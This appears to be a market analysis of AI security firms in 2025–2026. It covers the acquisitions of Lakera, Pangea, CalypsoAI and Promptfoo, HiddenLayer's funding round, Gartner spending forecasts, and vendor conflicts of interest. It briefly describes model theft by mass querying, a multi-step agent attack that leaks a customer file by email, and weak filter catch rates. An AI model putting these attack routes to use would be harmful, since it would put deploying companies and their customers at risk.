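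CrowdStrike, which like SentinelOne sells software that protects computers from attack, announced its purchase of Pangea on the same day that Check Point announced its purchase of Lakera. Pangea's products, which overlapped heavily with Lakera's, blocked prompt injection and jailbreaks and let a company control which topics its chatbots would discuss. CrowdStrike (2025) advertised "up to 99% efficacy" with a delay of under 30 milliseconds, based on its internal tests.

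The two buyers also made similar promises. CrowdStrike said it would offer the industry's first "complete AI Detection and Response", and Check Point promised the industry's "first end-to-end AI security platform". Customers had little reason to believe either company was first, because Cisco and Palo Alto Networks already sold broad AI security suites.

F5, which sells software and equipment for running and securing web applications, had announced a similar deal to buy CalypsoAI five days earlier, on 11 September. The price was more than four times what CalypsoAI had raised, according to SiliconANGLE's *F5 acquires AI security provider CalypsoAI for $180M* (2025). CalypsoAI was older than Lakera. Its lead investor, Paladin Capital Group, dates its founding to 2018 and names the data analysis company Palantir as a customer. F5 expected to complete the purchase by the end of September.

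F5's $180 million for CalypsoAI is the full purchase consideration, while Check Point's $190 million for Lakera is only net cash, so Lakera's full price was probably higher. Even so, the gap in price seems small next to the gap in test results. In the Edinburgh tests, CalypsoAI's filter caught 32% of attacks when the system prompt was attached, and Lakera's caught 71%. The buyers may have had newer versions or better tests of their own, but they were probably paying for staff, customers and a product they could start selling quickly, as well as for detection rates.

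Earlier the same month, Cato Networks, which sells network security as a cloud service, bought Aim Security, according to CyberScoop's *Check Point acquires AI security firm Lakera*. Aim sold a firewall for generative AI. Within about two weeks, four vendors had each bought a startup that protected companies' use of AI. Competitors were quickly buying the startups Check Point could choose from, which may have helped Lakera negotiate a higher price.

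### Lakera inside Check Point

Check Point has been gradually replacing the Lakera brand. Press reports from September 2025 used the names Lakera Red and Lakera Guard for the two products. In the version of the announcement now on its website, Check Point calls them Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security, so it seems to have changed the names even in its old press release. It also calls the filter AI Guardrails in its technical documentation. Waibl and colleagues could still test a free version of Lakera Guard under the old name in 2026.

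Lakera continued to publish research. In October 2025 it released an open-source benchmark that helps developers compare LLMs for use in agents. The benchmark does not help customers choose between Guard and competing filters.

In February 2026 Check Point added to its AI security products by buying Cyata, an Israeli startup that finds the AI agents a company is running and shows how each is configured and what risks it poses. Cyata looks for agents on employees' computers and in the online software a company subscribes to. Check Point said the purchase would give customers "full discovery, governance, and control of AI agents".

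Lakera's filter, Guard, only screens applications that a developer has connected to it, so it misses agents that employees set up without telling the security team. Cyata's software can find these agents, and the security team can then decide whether to connect them to a filter, restrict what they can reach, or remove them.

Check Point announced the Cyata purchase together with two other deals. It bought Cyclops, which keeps track of a company's computers and software, and took on the staff of Rotate, which made security tools for firms that manage other companies' IT. Check Point did not disclose the prices. *Check Point Announces Trio of Acquisitions Amid Solid 2025 Earnings Beat* cites a Calcalist report that the three deals cost about $150 million in total, including $85 million for Cyclops. That would leave about $65 million for Cyata and Rotate together, so Cyata cost far less than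 Lakera. *Check Point buys 3 Israeli startups for over $150m*, in Globes, puts the total slightly higher.

With Cyata, Check Point had products for red teaming, filtering prompts and replies, and finding the agents a company's staff were using. Neither the Lakera nor the Cyata announcement mentioned scanning model files. Check Point gave no sales figure for Lakera's products in its 2025 results, which came out only a few months after the purchase closed.

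## HiddenLayer, which stayed independent, and the market after the purchases

In September 2026, about a year after Check Point agreed to buy Lakera, HiddenLayer raised $100 million to keep growing as an independent company. Larger companies kept buying AI security startups throughout 2026, and investors kept funding new ones.

### From machine-learning models to agents

HiddenLayer started in March 2022, before ChatGPT, and at first protected machine-learning models of any kind. SiliconANGLE (2023) described a platform that detected and blocked attacks on such models. These attacks include tampering with a model file and stealing a model. A thief can copy a model without its file by sending it thousands of questions and training another model on the answers. Employbl's early company profile, *HiddenLayer*, describes software that needed no access to a customer's raw data or algorithms, which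 would have appealed to banks and defence agencies.

To catch that kind of theft, a security tool has to monitor a live model's inputs and outputs. Prompt injection also comes in through the inputs, so HiddenLayer could probably extend its product to LLMs more easily than a company that only scanned files.

Securing agents required more work, and in March 2026 HiddenLayer released a version of its runtime product that shows security staff what agents are doing and lets them investigate past activity. According to *The 10 Hottest AI Security Startups Of 2026 (So Far)* (Alspach, 2026), it also looks for attacks that unfold over several steps. For example, an agent that opens a customer file, summarises it and sends an email may do nothing suspicious at any single step. HiddenLayer later added Agent Harness Security, which covers agents that write and run code. On 30 November it announced further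 security and governance features (HiddenLayer, 2026).

HiddenLayer's two biggest customer groups are financial firms and large technology companies, and it also serves US defence and intelligence agencies. Booz Allen Hamilton, a large US government contractor, has invested through its venture arm, which may have helped with the defence work.

### The $100 million round

HiddenLayer (2026) announced its Series B, the second main round of venture funding, on 2 September. Delta-v Capital led the round, and Morgan Stanley joined as an investor. The round was twice the size of the company's Series A. Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Moore Strategic Ventures led that $50 million round in September 2023, according to Shearman & Sterling's *HiddenLayer raises 50 million series a financing* (2023). M12, Booz Allen Ventures and Ten Eleven Ventures invested in both rounds.

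HiddenLayer reported that it had signed more than 50 new platform customers in a year and that its ARR had grown more than tenfold. It gave no starting value for ARR, but its chief executive, Chris Sestito, told TechCrunch that ARR was now in the tens of millions of dollars, according to SiliconANGLE. The starting value must therefore have been below $10 million, and if ARR is now $20 million, it was below $2 million. In 2025, when the large vendors were choosing startups to buy, HiddenLayer probably had no more revenue than the ones that sold.

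More than 90% of the growth came from customers who signed in the past year, according to CFi.CN's *AI安全市场爆发式增长 HiddenLayer获1亿美元融资* (2026), a Chinese news report. If ARR rose from $2 million to $20 million, those customers would be paying at least $16 million a year, or roughly $320,000 each if there were 50. That is well above the average of around $125,000 for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS. One or two very large contracts could explain the difference. HiddenLayer's customers include an unnamed developer of frontier models with more than 700 million weekly users.

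This growth shows that HiddenLayer can win customers, but few of the new ones are likely to have reached their first renewal, so it is too early to tell whether the company can keep them.

When they announced the round, Sestito and his investors did not explain why HiddenLayer had not sold or say whether anyone had made an offer. Sestito said only that the money would let the company "keep growing the purpose-built team and platform". CFi.CN reports that HiddenLayer's long-term aim is to expand into other areas of cybersecurity, which would eventually make it a platform vendor itself.

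HiddenLayer's early funding may have given it more time to decide whether to sell. Its 2023 round alone was larger than the total any of Robust Intelligence, Lakera or Prompt Security raised before selling. But Protect AI sold after raising $108.5 million, so money can't be the whole explanation. HiddenLayer may still sell. Venture investors usually expect to cash out through a sale or a stock market listing, and the new round only postpones that.

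### How much companies spend on AI security

The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast in August that spending on "securing AI" would reach $2.835 billion in 2026, up 83% from 2025, and $4.783 billion in 2027. The category covers tools that protect AI models, applications and employees' use of AI. It excludes security products that merely use AI (Tarre, 2026), such as an assistant for security analysts.

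| Segment | 2026, $ million | Growth in 2026 | 2027, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI application security | 508 | 82.1% | 851 |
| AI usage control | 433 | 86.6% | 749 |
| AI governance platforms | 275 | 77.4% | 462 |
| AI gateways | 251 | 80.6% | 429 |
| Other | 1,368 | 83.9% | 2,292 |
| **Total** | **2,835** | **83.0%** | **4,783** |

Nearly half of the total is in "Other", which Gartner does not explain in its announcement. The first two rows, which are closest to what the five startups sold, add up to $941 million. Software Strategies Blog quotes a Gartner forecast that organisations will spend $247.5 billion on security of all kinds in 2026. The whole category is a little over 1% of that.

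No company seems to dominate yet. Prisma AIRS, with just over $100 million in annual recurring revenue, would have less than 4% of the 2026 market, and HiddenLayer perhaps 1%. Gartner expects large vendors to keep their lead in governance platforms and gateways, which often build on systems that customers already have. It sees many new startups in application security and usage control, and its analyst Shailendra Upadhyay expects larger security companies to buy them.

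### The case for selling and the case for staying independent

Palo Alto Networks makes the fullest argument for buying from a platform vendor. "Point solutions cannot solve this," the company wrote of securing AI agents, arguing that a model scanner cannot control an agent's behaviour and a runtime filter cannot govern its identity. Its product chief, Lee Klarich, said customers otherwise had to assemble a "patchwork of 'point products'" themselves or wait for older platforms to catch up.

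HiddenLayer sells more than a point product. Its platform finds a company's AI systems, scans models, simulates attacks and protects applications in use. In a March forecast, Gartner (2026) argued for AI security platforms because they can apply the same rules to the AI tools a company buys and those it builds. That argument favors broad products, which a specialist could also supply.

But large vendors have controls that HiddenLayer would find hard to match. In November 2026 CrowdStrike announced an "AI Kill Switch" that lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and stop it from restarting. CrowdStrike is well placed to do this because its software already runs on customers' computers. If a filter misses an injected instruction, the customer can use the switch to limit the damage.

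Investors in HiddenLayer argue that AI needs specialists. Dan Williams, a partner at Delta-v, said traditional tools "were built for code and infrastructure", not for models that an attacker can manipulate through their inputs. Upadhyay, who has no obvious stake in HiddenLayer, agrees that such tools often treat AI applications like any other software and need significant updates. He advises companies to add specialised AI tools to their existing security systems.

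This argument was stronger before 2024. Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point have since bought specialists, and a customer can now get specialised tools from any of them. The remaining concern is that a large vendor could more easily let its AI product stagnate, because AI security is HiddenLayer's entire business but only a small part of Palo Alto Networks'. So far, the buyers have kept investing.

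An independent company can also work with any vendor. In June 2026 HiddenLayer (2026) joined the partner programme for an AI gateway made by Databricks, a data company, so it can reach Databricks customers whichever firewall they use. A platform vendor can also sell to its rivals' customers, but it has less reason to make its product work equally well with a rival's equipment.

The clearest advantage of being acquired is in sales, since HiddenLayer has to find most of its customers itself. CFi.CN reports that HiddenLayer will spend most of its new $100 million on sales and resellers. The company has also recently hired a chief revenue officer and plans to expand in Europe and the Middle East. Much of the new money will therefore pay for the sales reach that Lakera gained as soon as Check Point bought it.

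Resellers also have to judge which startups will last. Justin Tibbs of Presidio, a large American reseller, told Alspach that his team was working out which early-stage companies it could succeed with, and was looking for "next-generation platforms". The purchases of 2024 and 2025 probably made it harder for HiddenLayer to win business, since a customer that chooses a startup now has good reason to wonder who will own it in a year.

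### Purchases and new startups in 2026

The 2026 purchases went well beyond filters for prompts and replies.

| Startup | Buyer | Date | Main product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acuvity | Proofpoint | February | Monitoring and control of AI use |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March | Automated testing and red teaming |
| Portkey | Palo Alto Networks | May | AI gateway |
| Enkrypt AI | Anaconda | August | Red teaming and runtime guardrails |
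| Opaque Systems | Anthropic | October | Protection of sensitive data while AI uses it |
| Fiddler AI | CrowdStrike | November (agreed) | Monitoring and explaining what agents do |
| Dreadnode | CrowdStrike | November (agreed) | Automated red teaming |

Acuvity most resembled Prompt Security. Its software monitors AI use in browsers and on employees' computers, including locally installed agents. Proofpoint (2026) promised to combine this software with its existing email and data protection. Enkrypt AI was more like Lakera. Anaconda, which distributes software to data scientists, said that Enkrypt's red teaming covered more than 300 attack categories and that customers could run its guardrails in their own environment.

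Portkey's gateway sits between a company's applications and the models they call. It sends each request to a suitable model, tracks usage to prevent runaway costs, and lets the security team inspect the traffic in one place. Palo Alto Networks (2026) completed its purchase of Portkey on 29 May and made the gateway part of Prisma AIRS.

CrowdStrike's two deals were the largest in the table with a reported price. The Wall Street Journal reported $400 million for Fiddler and $95 million for Dreadnode (Otto, 2026, *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*). CrowdStrike will pay part of this in shares handed over gradually as conditions are met, so its accounts may show lower prices, as happened with Protect AI and Prompt Security. It expects to complete both deals in the quarter ending in January 2027.

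Fiddler records how an agent reached a decision so that developers can find the step that went wrong. It also filters prompts and replies, which the company says adds less than 80 milliseconds of delay (Deutscher, 2026, *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M*). CrowdStrike already had a prompt filter from its 2025 acquisition of Pangea.

The repeat purchases weaken the claim that a suite spares customers a patchwork of products. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI to complete its suite and was adding Portkey ten months after that deal closed. According to Curry (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Targets AI Agents and Browser Security*, it had also spent $400 million on Koi, which tracks the AI tools and browser extensions on employees' computers. Check Point bought Cyata within months of completing the Lakera deal. The vendors are also assembling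 a patchwork, but they integrate the products themselves, and customers may reasonably pay to avoid that work.

Agents also created opportunities for new startups. AIR Security, founded in 2026, launched on 1 September with $50 million. Coding agents often pick up plugins and other outside tools without the security team knowing, and AIR checks these before an agent acts on them, according to SiliconANGLE's *AIR Security launches with $50M to build a firewall for AI agents* (2026).

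Other startups also raised money in 2026. WitnessAI announced $58 million in January, according to SiliconANGLE's *After raising $59M, WitnessAI debuts Agentic Security* (2026), and Straiker announced $64 million in June. Tenet Security launched the same month with $6 million from a round led by an early backer of SentinelOne, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Some investors in the newer startups had also backed startups that sold. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Robust Intelligence, co-led AIR's funding, according to AIR (2026). Citi Ventures, which had backed Lakera, invested in Straiker. These investors evidently thought the market was still open to newcomers despite the large vendors' purchases, although they may simply expect the same vendors to buy the new companies too.

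### When a model developer owns the testing tool

Promptfoo, which OpenAI has owned since March 2026, makes software that attacks an AI application through its chat window or programming interface, records which attacks work, and refines them. Because the software can also compare models from different developers, including OpenAI, the purchase creates a conflict of interest that the security vendors' purchases mostly do not.

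OpenAI (2026) announced its deal with Promptfoo on 9 March, subject to closing conditions. The deal appears to have closed within a week, because Promptfoo posted on 16 March that it had joined OpenAI. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, the founders, Webster and D'Angelo, said they joined for greater resources and access to research on the models themselves. The company had 23 staff, and the founders said teams at more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies relied on its tool.

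OpenAI is building Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for running agents. This should help customers find flaws earlier, and OpenAI's engineers can fix some of them in the model, which an outside tester cannot do. But OpenAI now sells both the agents and the test, so it has a commercial interest in results that make its own models look safe. Even without falsifying a score, the developers could bias the results by adding new attacks on rival models sooner or by being slow to support a rival's latest release.

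*Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, argues that businesses using several developers' models may therefore turn to neutral suppliers. One of its examples is Protect AI, which is neutral in only one sense. Its owner, Palo Alto Networks, does not compete with OpenAI to sell frontier models, but Protect AI is no longer independent of the security platforms. HiddenLayer is independent in both respects, although Microsoft's venture fund owns a stake in it and a frontier model developer is one of its customers.

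Promptfoo's open-source licence offers some protection if OpenAI starts to favour its own models, because anyone can read the code, run it on their own computer, or publish a modified copy. Promptfoo still lists support for models from Anthropic and other OpenAI competitors. But The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* notes that the commercial platform uses specialised models to generate attacks, and reading the open code may not reveal how well those attacks work against each developer's products.

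More developers may now depend on Promptfoo. In June OpenAI (2026) announced that it was winding down Evals, its own hosted product for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo instead. The shutdown is scheduled for 30 November, according to *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026). Promptfoo is easier to use with other companies' models because developers keep their tests in a file they control. But they must recreate existing tests by hand, and Gonzales warns that a test that silently stops running can be harder to notice than one that fails.

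OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards, under rules that include disclosing conflicts of interest. A company deploying agents on Frontier could take a similar precaution by having a supplier that doesn't sell models repeat the most important Promptfoo tests.
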